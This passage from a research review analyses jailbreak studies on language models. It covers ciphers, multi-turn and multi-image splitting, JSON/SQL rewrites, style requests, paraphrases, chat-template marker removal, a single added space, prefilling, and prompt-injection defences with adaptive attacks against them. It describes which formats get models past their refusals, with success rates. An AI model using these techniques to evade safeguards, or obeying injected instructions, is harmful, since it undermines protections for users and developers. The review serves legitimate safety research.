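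It is harder to define when two requests have the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues accept transformations that are clearly specified and reasonably preserve meaning, such as translation or splitting a text over several messages. They exclude attacks that exploit competing objectives, since these can change the meaning greatly. This is close to the distinction between format and framing attacks. They also propose a weaker goal because they consider it easier to study. It covers only attacks that people can understand and that work on several models and for many harmful purposes. One response they suggest is a guardrail that rewrites inputs as plain English. A later section covers this guardrail and its harmless controls.

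### The same text in one turn or several

To compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks, Broomfield and colleagues used a language model to expand AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, into 4,136 requests. They encoded every request with a cipher that replaces words with unrelated ones. In their harmless example, "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse". The model received the cipher's key and the encoded request either in one message or in pieces over several. They tested eight models that were current in the first half of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

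A language model scored the responses from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 in any run counted as a success. Under this lenient rule, a vague or partial answer counted as much as a detailed one.

On average, the attack succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single turn and 24.1% when the text was split across several turns, so splitting made little difference. The cipher may matter much more, since requests without one almost never succeeded in early tests. The researchers dropped those requests, so both versions used a cipher and this comparison cannot measure its effect. The pairs are also not perfectly matched, because the multi-turn version includes the model's replies to the earlier pieces.

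The average difference is small, but some individual differences are large, and they go in both directions. When prompts asked for the answer in Welsh, GPT-4's success rate fell from 58% with one turn to 4% with several. When they asked for it in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, GPT-4's rate rose from 42% to 48% and Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 26% to 40%, while Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 40% to 27%. Several turns are therefore not consistently more dangerous than one.

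Claude 3 Opus may be more vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns, but the sample may be too small to tell. Of the attacks that worked on it in either format, 41.7% worked only in several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. These percentages fit 5 and 1 attacks out of 12, or 10 and 2 out of 24, and the published standard errors suggest samples of around 100 requests or fewer. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time if 12 attacks succeeded, and 4% of the time if 24 did.

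Broomfield and colleagues also calculated success rates for only the prompts that the model had understood. With answers in the Caesar cipher, the rates rose from 20.2% to 38.6% for single-turn attacks and from 23.7% to 54.1% for multi-turn attacks. Like Wei and colleagues in the previous section, they expect such attacks to get stronger as models get better at ciphers. However, the filter may exaggerate the rise. A short refusal often gives no sign that the model decoded the request, so the filter could also remove some genuine refusals.

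### Text in one image or several

The same study tested models that accept images, using 500 harmful requests. In the image versions, the harmful phrase appears as an image of text, either whole in one image or split across several. The average attack success rate was 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several. The table gives each model's rates in English, averaged over several kinds of image.

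| Model | Text only | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 13.5% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.4% | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 8.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.2% | 50.2% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |

The last two columns are the better comparison, because both image versions tell the model to put the phrase together and carry it out, an instruction the text version does not need. GPT-4o shows the clearest effect. It complied no more often with one image than with text, but almost five times as often with several images. Gemini 1.5 Flash complied slightly less often with several images than with one.

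The lenient success rule makes the harm look greater than it was. GPT-4o's highest success rate in English was 50%, for a cipher that uses the colours of several images as its key, but its average score there was 0.20 out of 1. For Welsh text in a single image, its success rate was 86%, but according to a separate check, it understood only 3.6% of these requests. It could hardly have given useful help with requests it didn't understand, so either the judge or the check must have been very inaccurate. The English results are probably more reliable, but differences of a few points in this study don't mean much.

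Refusals carried over well to other languages in one case. Neither Gemini model gave a harmful response to any text request in Welsh or Tamil, although the check found that they had understood only 51% to 63% of them. GPT-4o's rate of harmful responses was 24% for Welsh and 8% for Tamil. Both languages are rare in web text (Welsh makes up 0.012% of the crawl that the researchers consulted). Google may have included these languages in its safety training, or the Gemini models' refusals may have generalised from English.

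### Plain requests, JSON and SQL

Structured data differ more from ordinary conversation than extra turns do. In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and had the model DeepSeek V3 rewrite each in JSON and in SQL, a database query language. One trained classifier counted harmful responses and another counted refusals.

| Model | Success: plain | Success: JSON | Success: SQL | Refused: plain | Refused: JSON | Refused: SQL |
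|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 17.0% | 88.7% | 99.4% | 81.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 62.3% | 96.2% | 88.7% | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.5% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 92.5% | 19.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6% | 83.7% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 0% |

These are some of the largest format effects in any paired study, but the success rates are not directly comparable. A plain request got one attempt, while a structured request got up to ten, each newly rewritten by DeepSeek, and counted as a success if any of them worked. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the requests that succeeded in SQL took 2.8 attempts on average. With a maximum of ten attempts, this average means that at most 80% of them succeeded on the first. The success rate for a single attempt in SQL was therefore no higher than about 71%, and probably lower. By the same calculation, the rate for JSON was no more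 than 14%.

The refusal rates are more reliable because they are shares of all prompts sent, so extra attempts do not automatically lower them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost every plain request but fewer than one in twelve SQL prompts. Part of this drop could come from DeepSeek's rewriting, if some SQL versions lost the harmful part of the request, leaving nothing to refuse. But softer wording cannot explain most of the drop, because the success classifier compares responses with the original request, and by that measure the SQL attack eventually worked for 141 of the 159 requests.

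Yoosuf and colleagues also assembled eight of their best attacks into a benchmark and ran each one once per request. The average success rate was 57.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.7% on Llama 3.2 90B, still far above the rate for plain requests. On each model, at least one of the eight attacks worked for every request. However, several of the attacks add role-play and an encoding to the structured data, so the averages reflect framing as well as format.

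The same caveat applies to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to consult its safety rules before answering. To save money, the researchers tried four attacks in sequence, using each new one only on the requests where the earlier ones had failed. The first attack succeeded on 46.5% of the requests, and at least one of the four succeeded on 77.9%. The researchers did not report a rate for plain requests to o1, so the size of the format effect on this model is unknown.

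Two versions of Llama 3 8B had extra defences. One used Circuit Breakers, which penalises internal activity linked to harmful output, and the other used latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model while disturbing its internal activity. The combined attacks never worked on these small models with the original encoding, so the researchers switched to a simpler one. At least one of the eight attacks then succeeded on 90% or more of requests for both versions, though LAT remained surprisingly resistant to the combined attacks. The combined attacks failed on 8-billion-parameter models with the harder encoding, while many had success rates above 90% on larger models. We would expect this pattern if an attack only works on a model that can decode it.

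Yoosuf and colleagues reserve "structure" for changes such as JSON and SQL. Unusually, they class Base64 and other encodings as changes of content, together with role-play and paraphrase. They conclude that safety training generalises reasonably well to changes of content. Base64 and SQL are both format attacks under the definition in the first section, so this conclusion also covers some format attacks.

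Their evidence on encodings doesn't support it very well. An encoding alone succeeded on Llama 3.2 90B for only 5.4% of requests, but the model also refused only 8.6% of the prompts. It mostly dealt with the decoding and went no further. When the researchers combined the encoding with JSON, the success rate was 91% and the refusal rate 1.3%. Adding role-play to JSON instead gave a success rate of 78.5%, the same as JSON alone. On this model, at least, the attacks succeeded mostly because of the format changes, and role-play added little.

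Some refusals in these results may come from a moderation filter rather than from the model's own training. The researchers accessed the larger models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and could not tell which filters were active. The results are also limited to models from 2024. A later section covers results on models from 2026.

### Was JSON in the safety training?

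Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that the gap between JSON and SQL on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o comes from differences in safety training. JSON appears in public collections of adversarial prompts, so developers have probably trained their models to refuse harmful requests in it, while SQL has not had the same attention. The researchers infer that safety training in one format does not necessarily carry over to another and that developers will have to cover each format separately.

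Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its safety data, so outsiders cannot check the premise. But the study's results for other syntaxes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet allow a partial test. Language models invented two of these syntaxes, Sylph and Symlogix, for the experiment, and each prompt had to include a definition of the syntax.

| Syntax | What it is | Success | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Query language | 88.7% | 7.9% |
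| Cypher | Query language | 82.4% | 20.0% |
| Protocol Buffers | Data format | 27.7% | 57.2% |
| Symlogix | Invented by GPT-4o | 23.3% | 72.0% |
| JSON | Data format | 17.0% | 81.0% |
| XML | Data format | 14.5% | 80.8% |
| YAML | Data format | 12.6% | 56.7% |
| Sylph | Invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.4% | 83.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84% of the prompts in Sylph, slightly more than in JSON. Sylph did not exist when the model was trained, so the safety training cannot have covered it. A high refusal rate for JSON is therefore poor evidence that the training covered JSON.

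The results also differ fairly consistently between data formats and query languages. Coverage could explain this if Anthropic's safety training included XML and YAML but neither of the query languages, or if refusals generalised from JSON to the other data formats but not to queries. Another explanation is that a query gives the model a different task, acting as a database and returning rows, and that this task matters more than the syntax. None of these experiments tests the effect of the task separately from that of the syntax.

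Refusals do not reliably carry over to new formats. Llama 3.2 90B refused 92.5% of the plain requests but complied with 71.1% of those in Sylph and 85.5% of those in Symlogix. However, the comparison undermines the inference that if a model refuses requests in JSON, its developers must have trained it on JSON. A stronger test would change the safety data and then measure refusals in each format.

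### When the format is an ordinary list

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with much more ordinary formats, namely instructions about what the answer should look like, such as "create a list of". These instructions are a borderline case of format attack because they change the layout of the response more than that of the request.

One experiment used GPT-4o to reduce each of 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets to its core phrase. A harmless request such as "create a list of healthy snacks" would become "healthy snacks". Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful responses more often to the full request than to the phrase. The increase was largest for Mistral's models, while Llama and Gemma models showed small increases or decreases.

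These pairs are weaker than they look, because the phrase "healthy snacks" does not ask for anything. A model can answer a harmful phrase by defining the term or warning about it, and its success rate will be lower for that reason alone. Xiao and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they added six styles to the same 50 core phrases. This has the same weakness, but it at least allows a comparison between styles. The average success rate over the 36 models rose by these amounts:

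- 1.5 percentage points for a list
- 3.5 for a code function
- 5.1 for a legal document
- 10.2 for a poem
- 13.4 for a news story
- 28.7 for Shakespearean English

Asking for a list has little effect. The legal style raised the rate in only 16 of the 36 models. The large increases come from unusual styles, and a news story or a poem changes the framing as well as the layout.

The training experiments are more informative. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, all in one style. This weakened its refusals generally, and most of all for harmful requests in the same style. Asking for a list in different words also had a strong effect, so the model was not responding only to an exact phrase. OLMo, a family of models with public training data, provides some evidence that ordinary training has a similar effect. The style phrases that raised attack success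 rates on OLMo were more common in its instruction data than those that did not.

Wei and colleagues point to gaps in safety data as a cause, and this result adds another. Training on harmless data in a certain format weakened refusals in that format, presumably because the model learned to associate the format with requests it should fulfil. If the same happens with SQL, the large amount of harmless SQL in a coding model's training data could be part of the problem, although none of these studies tested that.

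The remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few refusals in the same style as the harmless data. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style plus 50 safety examples. The table shows by how many percentage points fine-tuning changed the success rate of harmful requests in that style on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Style of the harmless data | No safety examples | Safety examples in ordinary wording | Safety examples in the same style |
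|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |

The last two columns are close to a direct test of whether the format of safety data matters, because they differ mainly in how the safety examples are worded. For lists, ordinary examples worked as well as matching ones, so refusals carried over. For poems, ordinary examples removed only about half of the damage, while matching examples removed all of it. Safety training in plain sentences can therefore work fully for a similar format but only partly for a more different one.

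A developer needs only fifty examples but has to know the style in advance. Xiao and colleagues also tested models on other styles after fine-tuning them on news stories or legal documents. SafeStyle had the lowest average attack success rate over six styles, but ordinary safety examples came within one percentage point of it. The matching examples seem to help mostly in the style they match. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether preference-based training would extend refusals to more styles.

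### Rewording without any change of format

If a model's refusals also fail when a request is merely reworded, then format may not be special. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, using 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 paraphrases of each question, with no instruction to get around a refusal. The researchers also produced 1,000 related questions by having a model without safety training answer the original question and then having GPT-4o write questions that would lead to those answers.

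The table gives the share of the 100 original questions for which at least one version or attempt succeeded.

| Model | Original, one attempt | Original, 100 attempts | Any of 1,000 paraphrases | Any of 1,000 related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 67% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 53% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 3% | 68% | 89% |

Repeating the original question 100 times barely helped on these models, so the number of attempts cannot by itself explain the high rates for new wordings. Older models often answered the original questions without rewording. Mistral 7B answered 35% of them on the first attempt and 70% within 100 attempts, so its results provide little evidence about generalisation.

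The 89% for related questions overstates how badly refusals generalise, because these questions differ from the originals in meaning as well as wording. They contain details from the harmful answers, which Addepalli and colleagues describe as cues that make a harmful response more likely. The paraphrases are a fairer comparison, though a paraphrase can also change the meaning by making the question milder.

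Counting any success among 1,000 is also a very generous rule. If the judge wrongly flagged one response in 1,000, a question would have a 63% chance of at least one false success. The judge seldom made this mistake with plain refusals, since the 100 repeats produced a rate of only 3%, but it may have done so more often with harmless answers to milder paraphrases. Requiring at least ten successes out of 1,000 lowers GPT-4o's rate for paraphrases from 67% to 38%, and requiring 100 lowers it to 6%.

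On average, about 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases of a question worked on GPT-4o, and these successes were concentrated in a minority of the questions. A typical paraphrase of a refused question is therefore refused too, or at least gets no harmful answer. SQL was far more effective against the same model. In the experiments by Yoosuf and colleagues, GPT-4o refused only 1.2% of the SQL prompts, and the requests that succeeded took about two attempts each. The two studies used different requests and different judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. An attacker can often find a plain-English paraphrase that works too, but it may take hundreds of tries.

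## Experiments that change the conversation template

The paired experiments changed the user's message and left the chat template alone. The template needs separate tests because developers put nearly all safety training examples inside the same markers, even though the examples cover many subjects and wordings. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests in general, or only those between these markers, and a test that uses the normal template cannot distinguish the two.

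### Who controls the template

In a hosted service, the customer's software usually sends a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system" or "user". The provider's software then adds the markers. Users can type text that imitates a marker, but *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a well-written library keeps each message within its assigned role.

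This protection was uneven in 2024. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) could remove the markers for GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, but not for Claude or Gemini, whose services offered no way to do it. They could write the beginning of the response for all three models.

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights gains little from changing the template, because they could also fine-tune the refusals away. Accidental changes may matter more, because a company that hosts an open model with a slightly wrong template could weaken the model's refusals for every user without noticing.

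Such mistakes are easy to make. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered the effect they describe through an error in another experiment. Only four of the eight model families they studied had papers that described the template used in fine-tuning. They also mention that someone could change the format deliberately, by intercepting the input on its way to the model or altering a template in a public software library.

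### Removing or replacing the markers

Jiang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. They removed all the markers, replaced the template with one made for other models, or kept the template and supplied the first few words of a compliant response. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled harmful. ChatML is a template from OpenAI. A dash means the test was not run.

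| Model | Normal template | Markers removed | Vicuna's template | ChatML | Response begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | – | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% | – | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | – | – | – | 83.5% |
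| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | – | – | – | 24.2% |

The last column has the largest numbers but is the least relevant here. It reports the prefilling attack, which supplies the start of a response and leaves every marker in place. Zhao, Cai and colleagues used the same attack to compare training losses. It exploits a model's tendency to continue what it has begun. Jiang and colleagues treat this attack and the marker changes as one vulnerability, ChatBug, but only the marker changes test whether refusal depends on the template.

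Removing the markers raised the rate of harmful responses on all five models where it was possible. Using another template usually did not. The two Llama models stayed at 3.3% or below, and Mistral gave fewer harmful responses in another template than in its own. Refusal in these three models does not seem to depend on the exact markers. It may depend on the input looking like a conversation, since a bare request looks more like text to continue, as in pretraining.

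The judges' disagreement about Vicuna fits this explanation. With the markers removed, 90.6% of its responses contained no standard refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 2 flagged only 40.4% as harmful. At least half of the responses therefore contained no such phrase and were not flagged as harmful. A model that continues the text instead of answering it might well produce responses like these. The explanation does not account for Vicuna doing badly with ChatML, or for GPT-3.5 doing as badly with Vicuna's template as with no markers.

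Jiang and colleagues also measured how removing the markers changed the probability of a chosen harmful response. Averaged over 50 requests, the probability rose by a factor of about 10¹⁰. The change per token is much smaller, because they measured up to ten response tokens, and ten tokens that each become ten times as likely give a factor of 10¹⁰. A response that was extremely unlikely to begin with can still be unlikely after such a rise.

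The low rate for Llama 2 in the table understates how much its safety depended on the markers. When Jiang and colleagues combined other attacks with the missing markers, the success rates on this model changed as follows:

- From 7.3% to 83.3% for GPTFuzzer, which generates attack prompts by repeatedly modifying existing ones.
- From 32.9% to 51.2% for GCG, the search for an added string.
- From 5.8% to 94.0% for ArtPrompt, which draws the sensitive words in text characters.

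Removing the markers alone reached only 12.7%, so for GPTFuzzer and ArtPrompt the combination did far more than the two separate effects added together.

### What the defences cost

Jiang and colleagues tried several defences on Vicuna, the weakest of the open models. One adds a safety reminder to the system prompt. Another, SafeDecoding, lowers the probability of unsafe responses while the model generates text. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks, for either 5 or 20 passes through the data. The last column gives the score out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation.

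| Defence | Markers removed | ChatML | Response begun | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% | 6.28 |
| Safety reminder | 16.3% | 2.7% | 63.3% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 6.02 |

Longer adversarial training nearly eliminated the problem. Jiang and colleagues call the resulting loss of helpfulness significant and compare it to the gap between the 70B and 7B versions of Llama 2. That seems a little harsh, since the drop is only 0.26 points and the other two defences reduced helpfulness by about as much or more while protecting far less. Some of the difference could also be noise, because each model has only one score.

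A bigger reservation is that the training and test examples came from the same pool, split 60 to 40, and included the same kinds of attack. The result shows that a developer can train a model to resist known template changes, but not whether that model would resist new ones. MT-Bench also uses ordinary conversations, so it would not detect whether the model had learned to refuse everything in an unusual template.

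### A single extra character

Lin and colleagues made a much smaller change. They added one whitespace character to the end of the completed template and sent 100 AdvBench requests to each model. The table gives the share of responses without a refusal phrase.

| Model | Normal template | Extra character |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
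| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues count this as a successful attack on six of the eight models. Four is a safer count, because Falcon already answered most of the requests and MPT's result changed by only six requests in 100. Lin and colleagues checked 80 responses by hand and found that the phrase-matching judge was wrong about 6, so small differences are unreliable. The other four effects are far larger than that error rate. The attack also worked on the larger Vicuna 13B, which went from 1% to 72%, but Llama 2 13B stayed at 0%.

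The suggested cause is how models split text into tokens. A tokenizer normally merges a space with the word that follows it, so a space is rarely a token by itself. Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text and found that a lone space most often comes before a number. When the extra character was added, the affected models often began their responses with a number too, which they never did with the normal template. A response that begins with "1." is probably a list of instructions, and few refusals begin that way.

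So the extra character may work partly like the prefilling attack, by making the response more likely to start in a way that refusals seldom do. If so, the weakness comes more from how strongly the first token affects the rest of the response than from a failure to recognise an odd template.

Llama 2 normally begins every response with a space, and Lin and colleagues suspected that this protected it. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna 7B on the same 1,000 general instructions, but put a space in front of each training sample for one copy. The attack then succeeded 23% of the time on the copy trained with spaces and 99% on the other. Since the copies differed only in this detail, the result is good evidence that familiarity with the space matters. However, other punctuation marks still worked against the copy trained with spaces.

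The extra character only slightly lowered Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but sharply reduced its refusals. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, and here the input differed from the training format by a single token.

The two studies suggest that template dependence varied a lot between models. Llama 3 8B kept refusing in a template other than its own and with an extra character, but gave harmful responses to half of the requests when the markers were removed. Vicuna failed all three tests. The newest models in both studies date from the first half of 2024, and providers have changed their models and interfaces since then, so these rates don't show whether the effect persists in models from 2025 and 2026.

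### Changing the system prompt instead

Unlike these experiments, the main experiments in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) vary only the system prompt and keep the encoding, the layout and the template the same. Each system prompt describes one of five personalities, such as a conscientious or an extraverted one. "Operational state" is the paper's term for the condition that earlier context puts a model in.

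The experiments covered three existing jailbreaks and seven open models, the newest from 2024. In 18 of the 21 model-attack combinations, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. The largest rise was on Llama 2 7B, from 2% to 58%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any personality.

The figure of 18 out of 21 exaggerates how general the effect is. It compares the highest of five rates with a single default rate, so chance alone makes a rise likely. Each rate is also based on 50 requests, and in 9 of the 18 cases the rise is one or two requests. By the same method, at least one personality lowered the success rate in 12 of the 21 combinations.

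The study offers almost no evidence about input format. A custom system prompt arguably changes the structure of the input, because it fills a part of the template that might otherwise be empty. But all five personalities do this equally, and under the attack with the largest rise, Llama 2 7B's rates for them ranged from 10% to 58%, so the spread must come from what the system prompts contain. By the definitions used here, this is closer to framing than to format.

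### Training a model to respect the template

Developers can also try to stop prompt injection by using preference training to teach a model what the parts of a template mean. In this attack, an outsider hides an instruction in material that the model is supposed to process, such as a web page or an email. The user is innocent, and the attacker controls only that material.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, built preference pairs for this purpose from an ordinary set of instructions and responses:

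1. Take an example with an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette".
2. Take an instruction from another random example, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and insert it into the data.
3. Mark the answer to the original instruction (the recipe) as preferred and the answer to the inserted one (the history of yoga) as rejected.

They then trained on these pairs with the standard DPO loss. The rule about which instruction counts determines the preferred response in every pair, so nobody has to judge the responses. In 90% of the examples, the inserted instruction comes directly after the data. In the other 10%, it comes after a fake response that makes the original task look finished.

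Chen and colleagues compared SecAlign with StruQ, an earlier defence that trains on similar inputs but uses only supervised fine-tuning. They argue that raising the probability of one good response does little to lower that of a particular bad one, because a model has so many possible outputs. On Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected response to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300. SecAlign did not affect the probability of the preferred response, although DPO can in theory make preferred responses less likely during training.

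None of the test attacks appeared in training. SecAlign reduced the success rate of manually written injections to 0%. Three methods that search for an effective string were harder to stop. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of these on each model.

| Model | No defence | StruQ (supervised) | SecAlign (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

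In this fairly direct comparison of supervised and preference-based training, the preference-based version generalised much better to these attacks. However, the test was narrow. It used 208 examples, and an attack counted as successful if the response began with one fixed word.

### What the model had learned

The follow-up, *Meta-SecAlign*, showed that the original training had partly taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the inserted instruction always came at the end of the data. When the user's real request came last, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returned nothing. On AgentDojo, a test in which models use software tools to complete tasks, the original training cut the share of completed tasks from 59.8% to 6.2%.

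In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues gave untrusted data a separate role in the template, so that the model has a reliable marker to learn from. They also put about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning of the data and used the model's own responses as the preferred and rejected answers. With all three changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. A version with self-generated responses but a fixed position for the instructions completed only 15.5%, the same as a version with varied positions but responses from an older OpenAI model.

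The new model also did well against unseen fixed attacks. On SEP, a test of whether models follow instructions placed in data, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.0%. The rate also fell on tasks unlike anything in the training data, for example from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another tool-use test. A revised version of the paper includes Qwen3.6 27B, a model from April 2026, which followed the injected instruction in 98.9% of SEP cases without the defence and 6.4% with it. Newer models therefore do not necessarily learn the boundary between instructions and data from their ordinary training.

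### Adaptive attacks on these defences

The protection is much weaker against an attacker who adapts to it. Even *Meta-SecAlign* reports that GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70B model and 20.7% on an 8B version.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, attacked the original SecAlign models, which had seemed almost immune to GCG. A model's attention controls how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and their method searches for text that concentrates it on the injected instruction. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on Mistral and 57% on Llama 3. The attacker could add up to 25 tokens, compared with 20 in the original tests, and success generally rose as the limit increased.

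Pandya and colleagues also found that the gradients GCG uses to guide its search gave it little advantage over unguided search. SecAlign's original scores may therefore have been due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. But their attacker has the model's weights and knows the full input, which they admit is often unrealistic. An outsider who plants text on a web page would usually know much less.

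In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a wider set of defences. They chose an adaptive attack for each of 12 defences, including Meta-SecAlign, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that rely on prompting alone let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models remain vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection is not solved.

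All of these results concern whose instruction a model follows, not whether a request is harmful. The question about yoga is harmless, and the model should ignore it only because it appears in the data. This training does not teach the model to refuse harmful requests that a user makes in the trusted part of the input, and both SecAlign papers exclude jailbreaks from their scope. Ordinary safety training, in turn, does not protect models against injections. The undefended Mistral and Llama 3 models had already gone through their developers' alignment training, and the strongest injections still worked on them about nine times out of ten.

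## Training experiments that hold out attack types

Most of the experiments so far used models whose safety data only the developer has seen, so outsiders could not tell whether a refusal in a given format came from direct training or from generalisation. Researchers who do the safety training themselves can find out by leaving one type of attack out of the data and testing the trained model on it. If the model refuses that attack more often than it did before training, it must have generalised from the other data.

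How sure researchers can be that a held-out attack is new to the model depends on which model they start from. A pretrained base model has had little or no deliberate safety training, so nearly all of its safety training comes from the researchers' data. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has already been through Meta's safety training, which may have included the held-out attack. Comparing the model before and after the researchers' training still measures the effect of their data, but part of that effect may be to strengthen something Meta had already taught.

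### What can be held out

Suppose a developer wants a model to decline questions about sport, and trains it only on plain questions about football. Different tests of whether this generalises would use:

- a plain question about tennis (a held-out topic)
- one of the football questions in different words (a held-out wording)
- a football question inside a story about a retired coach (a held-out framing)
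- a football question in Base64 (a held-out format)

If a model has learned to refuse questions about sport but applies that rule only to readable sentences, it could easily decline a question about tennis and still answer one encoded in Base64. Papers in this area tend to call any attack missing from the training data "out of distribution", whether it changes the framing of a request or its input format. A claim that training generalises to unseen attacks may therefore rest entirely on tests with new framings, and none with new formats.

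### Plain refusals and reworded requests

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) report one of the cleanest tests in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B base models on 5,000 plain harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. In a second version, the model also learned to reason about safety before refusing. The table gives attack success rates for both versions.

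| Test | Kind | 8B, refusals only | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | As in training | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | Wording | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | Framing | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher | Framing | 58.0% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Persuasion | Framing | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
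| PAIR | Framing | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

Jailbreak Chat is a collection of existing jailbreak prompts, and PAIR is an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt. Self Cipher relies on role-play and examples in ordinary language, not on an encoding as its name suggests. This study therefore has no held-out format.

Even so, the results for models trained on refusals alone suggest that safety training on plain sentences gives weak protection against attacks on format. Both models refused nearly all plain requests, yet failed on 40% or more of every held-out attack. The past-tense result is the most striking because the change is so small, like asking "How did people bake bread?" instead of "How do I bake bread?". Some of the failures may have occurred because a past-tense question can sound like a question about history, but a model that had learned to recognise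 the harm itself should still have refused.

More data of the same kind did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues also trained on a smaller set of 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests. Going from the small set to the large one cut the success rate of the past-tense attack from 66% to 50% on the 8B model and from 69% to 40% on the 70B model. But the success rate of Jailbreak Chat rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on the 8B model and from 55% to 70% on the 70B model. Refusals made up about a quarter of the small set and a seventh of the large one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of safety data.

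Wang and colleagues argue that these models have the knowledge they need to refuse but fail to use it. Their evidence is that attacks succeeded much less often when they sampled many responses and took the best. With 64 samples from the 8B model, the success rate dropped from 50% to 20% for past tense and from 92% to 32% for persuasion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that refuses only 3% of the time has an 86% chance of refusing at least once in 64 independent samples. The result shows that the models can produce a refusal, which requires much less than knowing that the request is harmful.

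### New topics and new framings after DPO

Preference-based training carried over further in two other studies, though neither held out a format.

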